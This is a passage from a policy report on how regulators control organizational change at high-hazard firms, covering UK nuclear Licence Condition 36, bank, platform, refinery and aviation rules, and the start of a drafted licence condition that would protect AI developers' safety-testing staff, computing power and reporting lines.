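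The auditors concluded that organizational changes had weakened Dounreay. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the site had taken on more contract staff, lost experienced workers and blurred responsibilities for health and safety. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, accepted that it needed a "culture change" but pointed out that the auditors had also found Dounreay "presently safe".

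British Energy took over eight nuclear power stations at privatization in 1996 and was soon cutting staff at both subsidiaries that held its licences. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites through its Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had no licence condition on reorganizations. It relied on voluntary agreements and on conditions written for quality assurance and changes to equipment.

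HSE's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Obligations* (2001) explains why HSE stopped relying on them. Licensees were making more and larger changes, and they increasingly resisted HSE's involvement when it might delay their commercial plans. HSE attached the new condition to every site licence at the end of July 1999. Most of it took effect the following April, which gave licensees time to write their procedures. The audit at Dounreay may have influenced the inspectors, but HSE's history of the condition does not mention the site, and resistance from licensees is the better-documented cause.

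In the spring of 1999, inspectors audited British Energy and assessed how well the voluntary system had worked, interviewing more than 250 people. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, filed the inspectors' report with the US regulator while opposing the transfer of a reactor's licence.

British Energy had planned its staff cuts on the assumption that there would be less work after privatization, but the work at its English subsidiary did not shrink. Contractors filled the gap, including some employees the company had just let go, and supervising them added to the remaining staff's work. The subsidiary had never formally established the minimum skills it needed to keep, and in several key areas it depended on a single expert.

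Both subsidiaries already had procedures for managing these changes, and inspectors had found them generally acceptable a year or two earlier. But managers had relaxed the preconditions for letting people go. A requirement to have a trained replacement ready before someone left could become a promise to "provide training", with no deadline. Managers signed some of the justifications after the employees had gone.

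The inspectors did not think any of this threatened the immediate safety of the power stations. They also met groups who believed that the cuts had made them more efficient. But they judged that staffing in a few key safety areas had fallen below what the work required, and told British Energy to stop its planned reductions until it had fixed the problems.

### The nuclear baseline

British licensees measure each change against a record called the nuclear baseline. The baseline lists the roles that could affect nuclear safety, how many people the licensee needs to fill them, and what skills those people must have.

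ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) guides inspectors on what a baseline should contain. The baseline can include staff at any level, since a maintenance worker can affect safety as much as a manager can. It also covers the people who write safety cases, independent reviewers and relevant headquarters staff. It has to include enough in-house expertise to specify contractors' work and judge the results, which ONR calls being an "intelligent customer".

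The licensee must give reasons for its staffing numbers. It has to allow for holidays, training and short illnesses by estimating the share of time each person is available. If a group has enough work for six people who are always available, but each person is available only 75% of the time, the licensee needs eight people. It must also show that anyone with several roles has time for them all, and that nobody both runs an activity and oversees it.

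A well-established licensee can justify its staffing levels by pointing to good safety performance at those levels. That is weak evidence where the main danger is a rare disaster, though ONR does not accept the current headcount alone as justification.

When staffing falls below the baseline, the licensee must have a way to cope in the meantime and a credible plan to close the gap, perhaps by recruiting or postponing work. The baseline should also identify the organization's vulnerabilities, such as a skill that only one person has.

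The British baseline is a much fuller record than the quality assurance description that American reactor operators submit, which may not include staff numbers. A British licensee that halved its team of auditors would depart from its baseline.

### Screening and the four categories

Suppose a site has eight engineers who check its safety cases, and managers want to replace three of them with contractors. They plan to keep the three engineers for six months to train the contractors. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes how the licensee should handle such a proposal.

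The managers first compare the plan with the baseline and assess how much harm it could do if it were a bad idea or badly carried out. They must leave the six months of training out of this assessment. Someone independent then challenges their choice of category, and the licensee records the change in a register.

Managers can't easily manipulate a change's category, because planned precautions don't count towards it. If they did, a promise of training might turn a serious change into a minor one, and nobody outside the company would check whether the training took place. The promises that managers at British Energy later relaxed were of this kind. The drawback is that a carefully planned change gets as much initial scrutiny as a careless one.

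ONR offers four categories as an illustration, and each licensee writes its own version.

| Category | Possible harm if the change goes badly | ONR's examples | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety standards, with possible effects beyond the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function significant to nuclear safety; merger or sale of the licensee | Submit the proposal and wait for ONR's formal agreement |
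| 2 | Significant reduction, affecting much or all of a site | Significant cut to a team with an environment, health or safety role; new shift patterns | Submit the proposal at least 20 working days before the change, and wait for agreement if ONR calls it in |
| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small cut to a team; transfer of responsibilities between departments | Record the change in a register that inspectors can sample |
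| 4 | Little or no effect | Cut to a team with little or no safety role; staff leaving when a project ends | Record the change in the same register |

Replacing three of the eight engineers would probably be a Category 2 change, while outsourcing the whole group might well be Category 1. The boundary depends on words such as "large-scale" and "significant", for which ONR sets no numerical thresholds. The licensee makes the first judgement, and ONR expects it to choose the higher category in borderline cases.

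Like the US commitment test, the British system does not require anyone to calculate how a reorganization changes the risk of an accident. It still requires a judgement about the possible harm, but this is easier because people can often agree that losing a whole group of safety engineers could be very serious without agreeing on how likely an accident would become. A manager who wants to avoid scrutiny can still argue that a cut is "small".

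In Category 2, the change can go ahead if ONR does not respond within the 20 working days. If ONR decides early not to review the proposal, it should say so in writing, and the licensee can start sooner. Category 1 has no such default. ONR can take as long as it needs, so it advises licensees to discuss these changes early and leave time for the assessment. If a licensee plans redundancies, ONR expects the licensee to tell it before the legally required consultation with employees begins.

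ONR expects few proposals to reach Category 1. It can also call in a Category 3 or 4 change, but it gets no advance notice of these and would first have to spot the entry in the register. The person proposing a Category 3 or 4 change can usually also approve it, once someone independent has reviewed the category. A wrong classification is therefore the easiest way for a harmful change to go unnoticed.

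### Legal powers and agreed powers

A Category 1 change requires ONR's agreement, which ONR calls a "derived" power. This power comes from procedures that the licensee wrote and ONR accepted, and ONR acknowledges that such powers have "no formal legal basis". The same is true of its power to call in Category 2 changes. The licence itself gives ONR three powers in this area: to approve the procedures, to halt a change and to consent to its restart.

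The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Clause 2 requires a licensee to implement its procedures as well as write them. A licensee that closed a major safety department without the agreement its own procedures required would probably breach the condition, and breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence. If ONR had approved that part of the procedures, the licensee could not remove the requirement beforehand without ONR's approval. ONR could also order the licensee to halt the closure.

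This structure allows a small site with few hazards to have a simpler procedure than a power station, although the same six clauses apply to both. The drawback is that ONR has to examine each licensee's procedures and check that people follow them.

ONR expects to use the power to halt a change only rarely. When it does, it should discuss its concerns with the licensee and try to agree on a way forward, after which the change can restart, amended if necessary. The power works best before people leave, because clause 6 lets ONR stop a redundancy programme halfway through but does not cover bringing back those who have already gone. ONR would have to rely on the duty in clause 1 to make the licensee rebuild the team.

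### Justifying the change and checking the result

For a change in the top three categories, the licensee must state its reasons and objectives, assess the risks and write an implementation plan. The risk assessment covers the transition as well as the final arrangement. In the case of the three engineers, the contractors might eventually do the work well, but the other five engineers could be overloaded while training them.

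The licensee must identify the steps that have to be completed before the change can safely proceed, and confirm that they have been. ONR calls these steps "enablers", and they might include recruiting a replacement or finishing a training course. ONR also encourages licensees to consult the affected staff, who often know things about their work that managers do not. For a large change, the plan can include points at which the licensee must stop and check.

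The most serious proposals should also go for advice to the licensee's nuclear safety committee, which a separate licence condition requires. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations, and an independent member must attend every meeting. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons.

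The committee cannot veto a reorganization, and the licensee appoints its members, although ONR can object to them. But managers who want to overrule the committee know that the regulator will read its advice and their reasons for ignoring it. The public record of OpenAI's reorganizations contains no comparable documents, and outsiders have had to guess whether anyone at the company objected.

During the change, the licensee should watch for early signs of trouble. ONR prefers "leading" indicators, such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs, to "lagging" ones such as accident rates. If the five remaining engineers begin working every weekend, managers can act before an error gets through.

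If a change could have serious consequences, the licensee may need to keep it reversible for a while. It could delay the engineers' departure until the contractors have completed several reviews without serious mistakes. This is expensive because the site pays two groups for the same work, and the licensee can no longer reverse the change once the engineers take other jobs.

After the change, the licensee reviews whether it went as planned and achieved its objectives, because a reorganization that looked sound when it was approved can still fail months later. The licensee must also update the baseline.

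### Small steps, empty posts and the head of safety

A licensee could avoid Category 1 by dividing a large cut into small ones. For example, it could reduce a safety team from 20 people to 10 by cutting two posts every few months and classifying each cut as a Category 3 change. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look for it in the register.

The licensee has to consider related changes together and classify them by their combined effect. For a large reorganization, it can write an overarching proposal that explains how the parts fit together, while each part still goes through its own assessment. Considering changes together also helps the licensee, because the manager of one project might otherwise count on support from a department that a colleague is about to cut.

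Licensees must also regularly review the total effect of past changes. These reviews can catch a decline that nobody planned, as when five managers each make a small, sensible cut to the same area without knowing about the other cuts.

Staff depletion is harder to catch because there may be no proposal to classify. The change procedure does not normally apply when an equally qualified engineer replaces one who leaves. But if the post stays empty for a long time, ONR considers it good practice to assess the vacancy as if it were a change. An absence of more than four weeks also calls for a formal risk assessment of the affected duties.

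ONR's *LC 36*, the guide that inspectors use on site visits, lists other signs of decline, including persistent staff shortages, delayed maintenance and posts held for long periods by people without the required qualifications. Inspectors should check that people can realistically do their jobs, since a full organization chart does not prove that they can. If managers cannot justify the shortage, ONR can act under clause 1 without identifying a decision to reorganize.

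A licensee can also weaken a safety function without losing any staff. ONR gives the example of downgrading the head of safety so that he or she no longer sits on the board or executive team. The board then loses independent and authoritative advice. ONR extends change control to the board itself, because new directors may know much less about nuclear safety than those they replace.

### Use, cost and delay

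In an early case, in the summer of 2000, British Energy's English subsidiary proposed moving the operators at its Hinkley Point B power station from three shifts a day to two 12-hour shifts. This would reduce handovers but could leave operators tired. HSE agreed to an extended trial with limits on excessive hours and direct monitoring of fatigue. It did not specify which power it used, though a change in shift patterns is now one of ONR's examples for Category 2. The trial let both sides gather evidence on a question that neither could have settled from documents.

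More recent examples come from Dounreay, where inspectors examined in August 2023 how the site had managed joining Magnox Ltd, another nuclear operator. They rated its compliance with the condition Green, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2023). In April 2024 the site began a reorganization called "Fit for the Future". ONR's *Dounreay* (2024) describes a later inspection of its progress, in which inspectors interviewed people in key roles across the new organization. ONR's *Dounreay* (2026) records another Green rating, for organizational capability, in June 2026. These inspections show that ONR continues to check a reorganization after it has begun, but not that the condition has prevented an accident, which would be very hard to establish.

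British Energy's experience is the best evidence of delay. *The strategy of closure*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the inspectorate had formally closed only six of its 103 recommendations by the time of a progress report published after the audit. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, said he would not "sanction any further reductions in safety-related staff" until the company had dealt with the findings. He did not expect it to finish much before the end of 2002, more than three years after the audit.

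The inspectorate was discussing an approach to the hold under which only changes that both affected safety and reduced staff would have to wait, so other reorganizing could go ahead. British Energy was also responsible for some of the delay, since it had not yet submitted even an initial proposal on 30 of the recommendations. Williams called its progress slower than he would have liked but "not unreasonable".

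The delay cannot all be blamed on the licence condition either, because the inspectors based their call for a halt on an audit they had done before the condition existed. But the delay does show that once a regulator has lost confidence in how a company manages job cuts, it may hold them up for three years, which is a long time for a company trying to save money.

HSE said in 2001 that the condition was "not an impediment to legitimate business practice" and that licensees accepted the regulator's interest in their organization. HSE was describing its own rule after little more than a year of use. Neither HSE's history nor ONR's guides estimates what the condition costs licensees, so there is no British equivalent of the figures the American industry collected.

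The paperwork is substantial. The industry's guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), runs to 81 pages. A licensee also needs trained people to assess proposals, maintain the register and keep the baseline up to date. ONR argues that the baseline should add little work, because any organization has to know what staff and skills it needs. But British Energy had operated reactors for three years without a list of these at its larger subsidiary, which suggests that companies do not always identify their needs without being prompted.

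### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

The British government is trying to make nuclear regulation faster and cheaper. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) proposed what he called radical reforms to a system he thought added too much cost. The government accepted all 47 recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

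So far the reforms have left Licence Condition 36, which covers organizational capability, in place. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, identified three likely changes to site licensing: a new commission to make regulatory decisions, simpler safety cases and a less cautious approach to risk. It described no change to Licence Condition 36. In April 2026, a month after the government responded to the review, ONR reissued its inspection guide to the condition with the same six clauses.

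ONR could still change how it applies the condition. In June it replaced its guide to assessing safety cases with a simpler one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). It is also revising the broader principles behind all its assessments, and the final version is expected in December (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026). Because the four categories and the 20 working days appear in ONR's guidance and licensees' procedures, not in the condition itself, ONR could relax them considerably without amending any licence.

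## Controls lighter than regulatory approval

Both nuclear rules let a regulator stop some reorganizations before they happen. Other industries use weaker controls, and most keep the decision inside the company. Some laws give the decision to directors instead of the managers who run the business. California requires oil refineries to study a staffing cut before making it. European aviation law requires a regulator's approval, but only for a narrow class of changes.

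These controls work differently from one another. Suppose an AI developer has a head of safety and 20 people who test its models. Its managers dismiss ten of the testers to save money. The head keeps the job and still reports to the same executive.

### Board consent to removing the head

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a head of compliance, who checks that the company obeys the Act. Under Article 41, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company cannot remove this person without the prior approval of its "management body", roughly its board. The head reports directly to that body and may warn it about risks that the platform creates.

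EU law protects a bank's head of risk management in a similar way. Under Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, before the amendments in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663* (2024), a bank could not remove this person without approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the board when it oversees the executives.

Article 41 mentions both the supervisory and the managerial functions of the body but doesn't restrict the vote to either, so an executive who wants to remove the head of compliance may be able to vote on the removal. At a bank, that executive would have to persuade the people who supervise executives.

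The bank rule also requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager with no competing responsibilities, although a smaller bank can give the role to another senior person who has no conflict of interest. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says the risk function must take an active part in all material decisions about managing risk and be able to report to the board independently of senior management.

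Such a rule would have required OpenAI to get its directors' consent before moving Aleksander Mądry from Preparedness to other work in 2024. It probably would not have required consent when his successor left the role for an internship on another team, because the law restricts removal and people can still resign. Managers can therefore still push out a head of safety by cutting the budget and holding important meetings without them until they resign.

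It is hard to tell how often these rules protect anyone, because a board that refuses to dismiss its head of risk has little reason to announce it, and a chief executive who expects a refusal may never propose the dismissal.

### Facebook's independent privacy committee

The FTC accused Facebook of violating a 2012 privacy order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new controls for 20 years, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook's board to create a privacy committee of independent directors, who cannot be executives or employees of the company.

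Facebook must name one or more compliance officers, including its chief privacy officer for product, to run its privacy programme. The committee must approve each appointment, and only a majority of the committee can remove an officer. Without control over appointments, managers may choose someone they will never want to remove, and the limit on removal would then have little effect.

The order also makes it harder for the company to replace committee members with friendlier directors. The board can appoint or remove a member only if a separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, recommends it.

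Directors usually depend on managers for information, but the privacy committee also hears from an outside assessor. The assessor examines the privacy programme every two years and meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present. The company needs the committee's consent to appoint or remove the assessor, and an FTC official must approve the choice.

The order does not set a minimum number of privacy staff, though, and in October 2025 the company, by then called Meta, cut its risk organization. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) repeated a New York Times report that more than 100 people lost their jobs, and that most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti announced the cuts in a memo, telling staff that Meta needed fewer of them. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu,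 2025) gave his title as chief compliance and privacy officer of product, which appears to make him the officer whom the order names and whom the committee was meant to protect from management.

Protti's memo said that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quoted his conclusion that "we don't need as many roles". He may have been right, since software can apply the same check consistently to thousands of small product changes. A rule based only on the number of reviewers would have treated any such improvement as a loss.

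How much Meta automated is in dispute. In May, NPR (2025) reported on Meta's plan to automate reviews of product risk. Current and former employees said Meta's agreement with the FTC required it to review products for privacy. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people still handled new and complicated problems. But internal documents showed that it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

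An independent committee would be well placed to judge that dispute, but the order gives it no vote on staff cuts. The order does require Meta to re-evaluate its privacy programme after any material change to its operations, and managers must brief the committee every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC each quarter that the programme complies in all material respects. Any of these steps might reveal that Meta had cut too many staff, but the reviewers could be gone by then, as many of Twitter's were before the government described the effects in court.

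Meta must also tell the FTC within 14 days about changes to its corporate structure. The order's examples are creating, merging, selling or dissolving a company, so Meta would probably not have to report a layoff.

### Review before a refinery cuts staff

California's refinery rule applies directly to staffing cuts. The state adopted it in 2017, five years after a chemical release and fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. It resembles a recommendation the Chemical Safety Board made after the Texas City explosion.

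Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a refinery must appoint a team to assess certain changes before making them. These include reducing staffing, lowering the grade of employees who do a job, changing the length of shifts and increasing employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. The rule covers operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, and emergency response, and applies only to changes that will last more than 90 days.

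The refinery first checks that its job descriptions are accurate, which gives the team a modest baseline. The team then considers how complex the work is, how long it takes, how much experience people have and how tired they are likely to be. It records its findings and recommendations. The refinery manager must certify that the assessment is accurate and tell the affected employees before the change takes effect.

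Affected operating and maintenance employees and their representatives take part throughout the assessment. They can see the documents behind it, including trade secrets, though the refinery can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Employee participation could be very useful at an AI developer, where the testers may be the only people who know which dangerous capabilities will go unchecked after they leave. But testers also have an interest in keeping their jobs, and managers will take that into account when they read the assessment.

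The 15% threshold is most naturally read as applying only to increased responsibilities. If so, a refinery gains nothing by splitting a large staffing cut into small ones, but it needs an assessment for every cut that lasts long enough, even of a single post.

The 90-day threshold would suit AI developers less well. A developer could avoid an assessment by moving half its testers to other work for 80 days, releasing a model and then moving them back. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024), which covers one refinery area, is slightly stricter. It also treats changes lasting more than 90 days as permanent, but it requires a review of temporary changes made to prepare for a strike. The Washington State Legislature's *Management of organizational change* uses the same 90-day and 15% thresholds as California.

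The main weakness of California's rule is that managers can ignore the assessment. For several other kinds of safety study, such as an analysis of what could go wrong in a process, a refinery can reject a recommendation only if it shows in writing that the recommendation rests on a factual error, is irrelevant to process safety, or is infeasible for reasons beyond cost. This requirement does not cover staffing assessments. A team could therefore recommend keeping a second operator, as BP's internal reviews did, and the manager could remove the post anyway. The state can demand to see the documents, but the refinery does not need its approval to make the change.

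Employees may also lose some of their influence. The Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group, challenged the rule in two lawsuits in 2019, arguing among other things that it conflicted with federal labour law. California settled and agreed to propose amendments. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a refinery would satisfy the duty to let employees participate if it gave them advance notice and considered what they said. It would not have to accept their recommendations, or wait if the union failed to choose a representative. The department's notice about the proposal, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), scheduled a hearing for January 2026 and gave no effective date for the amendments.

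The *Initial Statement of Reasons* also gives the only official assessment of whether any of these controls worked. It reports "significant improvements in safety performance" since refineries complied with the 2017 rule, but adds that the industry still has "significant upset events". This is weak evidence that reviewing staff cuts improves safety, because the department was defending a rule it had helped to write and gave no figures. The rule also introduced many other requirements, including new studies of how equipment wears out, and any of them could account for the improvement.

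### Approval of an airline's reporting lines

EU aviation law gives a regulator the final say mostly over who is responsible to whom. An airline must have "clearly defined lines of responsibility and accountability", and a senior person called the accountable manager must have direct responsibility for safety and the authority to pay for everything the rules require. ORO.GEN.130, a provision in the annex *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations*, requires the aviation authority's prior approval for any change affecting those lines.

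The airline has to apply before the change and wait for formal approval, whereas under the US nuclear rule the authority's silence counts as consent. In its guidance, *AMC/GM to Annex III (Part-ORO)*, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) tells airlines to apply at least 30 days ahead.

An airline would need approval to make its safety manager report to the director responsible for punctuality rather than to the accountable manager. Replacing the safety manager normally requires only notice, as EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014) explains, unless the accountable manager is also the safety manager. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2019/019/R* (2019) set the notice period at at least 20 days. The law therefore protects the safety manager's place in the organization but not the person who holds it, which is almost the reverse of the rules for banks and online platforms.

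Requiring approval for changes to reporting lines has practical advantages for AI. A regulator can compare two organization charts without knowing how many testers a new model needs, and it is usually easy to tell when the change happened. The requirement would also have applied to OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026.

But the word "any" is so broad that a literal reading could require approval when an airline merges two junior supervisors' posts. EASA does not seem to want to narrow it. Its *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation* would update the application procedure but leave the list of changes that need approval as it is. That suggests the rule is tolerable to administer, but it is not evidence that refusing a change has ever made an airline safer.

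### Dismissing half the testers

Only the refinery rule would clearly require the AI developer's managers to do anything before dismissing ten of its 20 testers.

| Control | Who decides | What triggers it | What happens when ten testers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | The board, possibly including executives | Removal of the head of compliance | The board gets no vote |
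| EU bank directive, Article 76 | The board, as overseer of the executives | Removal of the head of risk | The board gets no vote |
| FTC order on Facebook | A committee of independent directors | Appointment or removal of a compliance officer | The committee gets no vote but can question managers and the assessor later |
| California refinery rule | Management, after a written assessment | A staffing cut lasting more than 90 days | A team assesses the cut first, and managers can then go ahead |
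| EU air operations rule | The aviation authority | A change to lines of responsibility | The developer needs no approval if the lines stay the same |

Three of the laws also contain a standing duty that could apply. Article 41 requires the compliance function to have sufficient resources, and Article 76 requires a bank's board to ensure adequate resources for managing its material risks. An airline must have enough qualified staff for the work it plans. If a team shrank from twenty testers to ten, a supervisor could use any of these duties to ask whether ten were enough, but probably only after the reduction.

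The airline rule might do a little more. Airlines must notify the authority of changes that do not need approval, under a procedure the authority has accepted. If that procedure covered staff cuts, the authority would at least hear about the dismissals. And if the remaining ten testers could not do all the work, managers might have to give some of it to another department. That could change the lines of responsibility, which would require approval.

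Under the bank rule or the Facebook order, a head of safety who is hard to dismiss could still make a difference by telling directors that the cut will leave models untested. The directors can overrule management if they are worried enough. But the head may say nothing if they proposed the cut or have seen colleagues lose similar arguments.

Combining the refinery's trigger with Facebook's committee would be an improvement. Before the developer could dismiss the testers, a team including some of them would assess the effect, and independent directors would vote on the plan. The directors already know the company, so they could probably decide faster than a new regulator. They could also see confidential plans without the company sending those plans to the government.

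They would also share the company's interest in releasing its next model on time. Their votes, and what the testers told them, might stay inside the company. Under Britain's notice with call-in, the same kind of assessment goes to a regulator with no stake in the launch.

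## Drafting the condition for an AI licence

Nobody appears to have published a licence condition on reorganizing AI safety staff. The draft below is original, apart from the parts credited to nuclear rules or to published AI proposals. Its percentages and deadlines are starting points, because no regulator yet has enough experience with AI developers to set them confidently.

Most of the borrowed AI material comes from a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and from ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law covering the few developers that train the largest models. Neither sets out a procedure for approving reorganizations. ARI had complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and its blueprint would have the government set minimum standards and check that developers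 meet them.

### Step 1: choose the functions

The easiest option is to list the developer's existing safety teams in the condition. Britain's nuclear condition is much broader. It covers any change that may affect safety, and ONR expects licensees to assume that every post could affect safety until they can show otherwise. The draft falls between the two and covers only the functions that the regulator relied on when it granted the licence.

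If the regulator relied on a developer's testers to notice whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, biological testing goes on the list of functions that the developer needs approval to reorganize. To decide whether to list another function, the regulator can ask whether it would have refused the licence, or added another condition, without that function. Long-term alignment research would qualify only if it influenced the licensing decision.

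ARI's blueprint has a checklist of risks that someone at the developer should be evaluating: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. A function can also depend on people who do no safety work. ONR's guide covers finance and procurement staff, and decisions by a parent company, where these could affect safety. At an AI developer, the person who allocates computing power can stop a testing programme without reassigning any testers.

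The list should not include everything remotely connected with safety. The Safety Directors Forum warns British nuclear operators that a wider baseline takes more staff to manage and can distract them from the most important roles. It also warns that people left off the list can feel devalued. At an AI developer, this could lead specialists to leave, since they can easily find other jobs. The list is too long if most entries in the change register are unrelated to the regulator's reasons for granting the licence.

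Naming teams in the condition is the worse mistake, and a clear sign of it would be lawyers arguing over whether a team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a dispute, in which OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. If the condition named functions instead, the regulator would ask who now did each of the team's tasks.

The middle course also has a weakness, because it gives an applicant a reason to persuade the regulator to rely on as little as possible, perhaps by promising to use outside testers. The regulator could respond by requiring every licensee to have certain functions and by treating a contract with outside testers as part of the relevant function. The FRONTIER Act would set a similar minimum for developers' published safety frameworks, though not for their staff.

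### Step 2: write the baseline

The baseline records what each function needs. Under the Safety Directors Forum's method, the licensee first lists its activities, then decides which expertise it must keep in-house, and then works out the posts, staff numbers and skills required. The entry below is an invented example for an AI developer's biological-risk testing.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
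| Tasks | Test every new frontier model before release and after each major update, and report the results to the people who decide on release |
| Skills | Virology, test design, and drawing out abilities that a model does not readily show; at least two people with each |
| Posts | 20, based on a written estimate of the work for five models a year |
| Computing power | Enough to finish all tests within 15 working days, and at least 1% of the developer's total use each quarter |
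| Access | The versions that engineers use, including those without safeguards, within two working days of the end of training |
| Reporting line | To the chief executive, through nobody responsible for launches or revenue |
| Authority | The head of testing can delay a release for 15 working days, and only the board can overrule this, in writing |

The entry for computing power sets both a percentage and a deadline for finishing the tests, because each covers a weakness in the other. An auditor can check the percentage against the developer's usage records, but 1% may be too little if new tests need far more computing power. The deadline would then require the developer to provide more, though managers could meet it by dropping the slowest tests. The percentage also has to apply to a short, fixed period, here each quarter. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power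 it had secured to date, over four years, but did not specify how that share would be spread across those years.

A developer may be tempted to list its current staff and call them adequate. This has probably happened if the required posts match the payroll exactly in every function and nobody can produce the workload estimate. ONR does not expect a detailed analysis of every task behind the staffing numbers because it considers that impracticable. It puts more weight on indicators of whether the work is getting done. That approach suits AI because nobody knows how many testers a new model needs.

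ONR expects a licensee to review its baseline at least once a year. It also suggests "hold points" before a new phase of work, when the licensee confirms that it has the people for that phase. For an AI developer, the natural hold points are the start of a large training run and the decision to release a model. New nuclear operators usually run their change-control procedures for about 12 months before ONR decides on a licence. Developers that are already training models could not realistically wait that long, but even three months of records would show whether managers used the baseline.

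### Measuring more than headcount

Headcount becomes a less reliable measure of how well a developer tests once AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, do part of the testing. One developer might cut its testers from 20 to 12 and test more thoroughly because agents have taken over the routine work. Another might keep all 20 but let them approve results they don't have time to read.

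The nuclear industry has a comparable problem with contractors, whose work a British licensee must be able to specify and judge. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) lists decisions about contractors as direct contributors to several serious events, including the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. An AI developer likewise needs people who can design the tests its agents run and recognize a bad result. The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a contractor, cannot be held responsible for its work. Agents that run on the model they are testing may also share its blind spots, so the baseline should record which model they use.

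Testing can weaken even if nobody leaves, because the number of models can grow. If 20 testers handle five models a year, each model gets four person-years of work, but only two if the number of models doubles.

The two effects can combine. Suppose agents hold 100,000 test conversations with one model and wrongly mark 20 dangerous answers as harmless. If staff read a random 2% of the conversations, the chance that they see at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the same staff have to cover ten such models, they can read only 0.2% of the conversations for each, and the chance for each model falls to about 4%. Staff could do better by choosing suspicious conversations, but somebody would need the time and skill to work out what looks suspicious.

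ARI's blueprint contains useful measures, although ARI designed them for overseeing automated AI research. Developers would report what share of AI output people examine, and whether its volume and speed still let them assess it properly. The baseline could adopt these and add:

- person-hours of testing per model;
- tests that were late or unfinished when a model was released;
- how many deliberately planted failures the reviewers catch.

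The last measure is the hardest to fake. A reviewer who clicks through 500 conversations an hour will have a high review rate but probably miss most of the planted failures. This measure is still a poor guide to dangers that nobody has thought of planting.

### Step 3: set the triggers

A trigger can be an event, such as closing a team, or an effect, such as leaving a function below its baseline. Events are easier to identify, but managers can avoid them by calling a closure a "realignment". Effects are harder to avoid but also harder to prove. In the draft, a developer that disbands, merges, shrinks or moves a function must compare the new arrangement with the baseline, and the effect determines how much control applies.

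Developers should measure cuts from the baseline, not from current staffing. Suppose the rule covers cuts of 15% or more, and managers remove two of 20 testers every three months. As shares of the staff at the time, the four cuts are 10%, 11%, 12.5% and 14%, so the rule covers none of them. Measured from the baseline, the total reaches 20% with the second cut and 40% after a year. For this to work, a small cut must not lower the baseline, and only the regulator should be able to accept a lower one.

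A developer that hires ten testers beyond its baseline should be free to let them go later. Otherwise, it would have a reason not to hire them. ARI wants federal safety standards never to fall below a level already set. That rule makes sense for a minimum that applies to every developer, but applying it to each firm's actual staffing would penalize firms that hired more people than required.

Depletion needs separate triggers because there may be no decision to review. The draft treats a function as depleted if any of these is true:

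- At least 15% of its posts have been empty for 30 days.
- It has had less computing power than the baseline requires for a full quarter.
- It received a model too late to finish testing before release.
- Managers released a model before the tests were finished or despite a recorded objection from the head of testing.
- Its workload measures have been worse than the baseline allows for 30 days.

The developer then has to report the shortage and explain how it will recover. Requiring approval would make little sense, because nobody chose the shortage. ARI's rule that no developer should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone is worth copying, because the regulator would otherwise hear about shortages only from unhappy employees. The developer could still be penalized for failing to fix the shortage.

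If the register of changes is nearly empty while overdue tests pile up, the triggers depend too heavily on formal decisions.

### Step 4: sort the changes

The draft borrows from both nuclear systems. As in the US rule, the test is whether a change would leave the developer with less than the regulator accepted. The level of control then depends on the possible harm, as in Britain. Requiring approval for every change would be simple, but the regulator would spend much of its time on trivial moves.

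| Change | Prior approval | Notice with call-in | Register only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbanding | The function ends, or nobody has overall charge of it | Another group takes over the function with its staff, resources and authority intact | The team changes its name |
| Merging or moving | The function comes under someone below the chief executive who is also responsible for launches or revenue | The function gets a different senior manager without that conflict | The function moves office |
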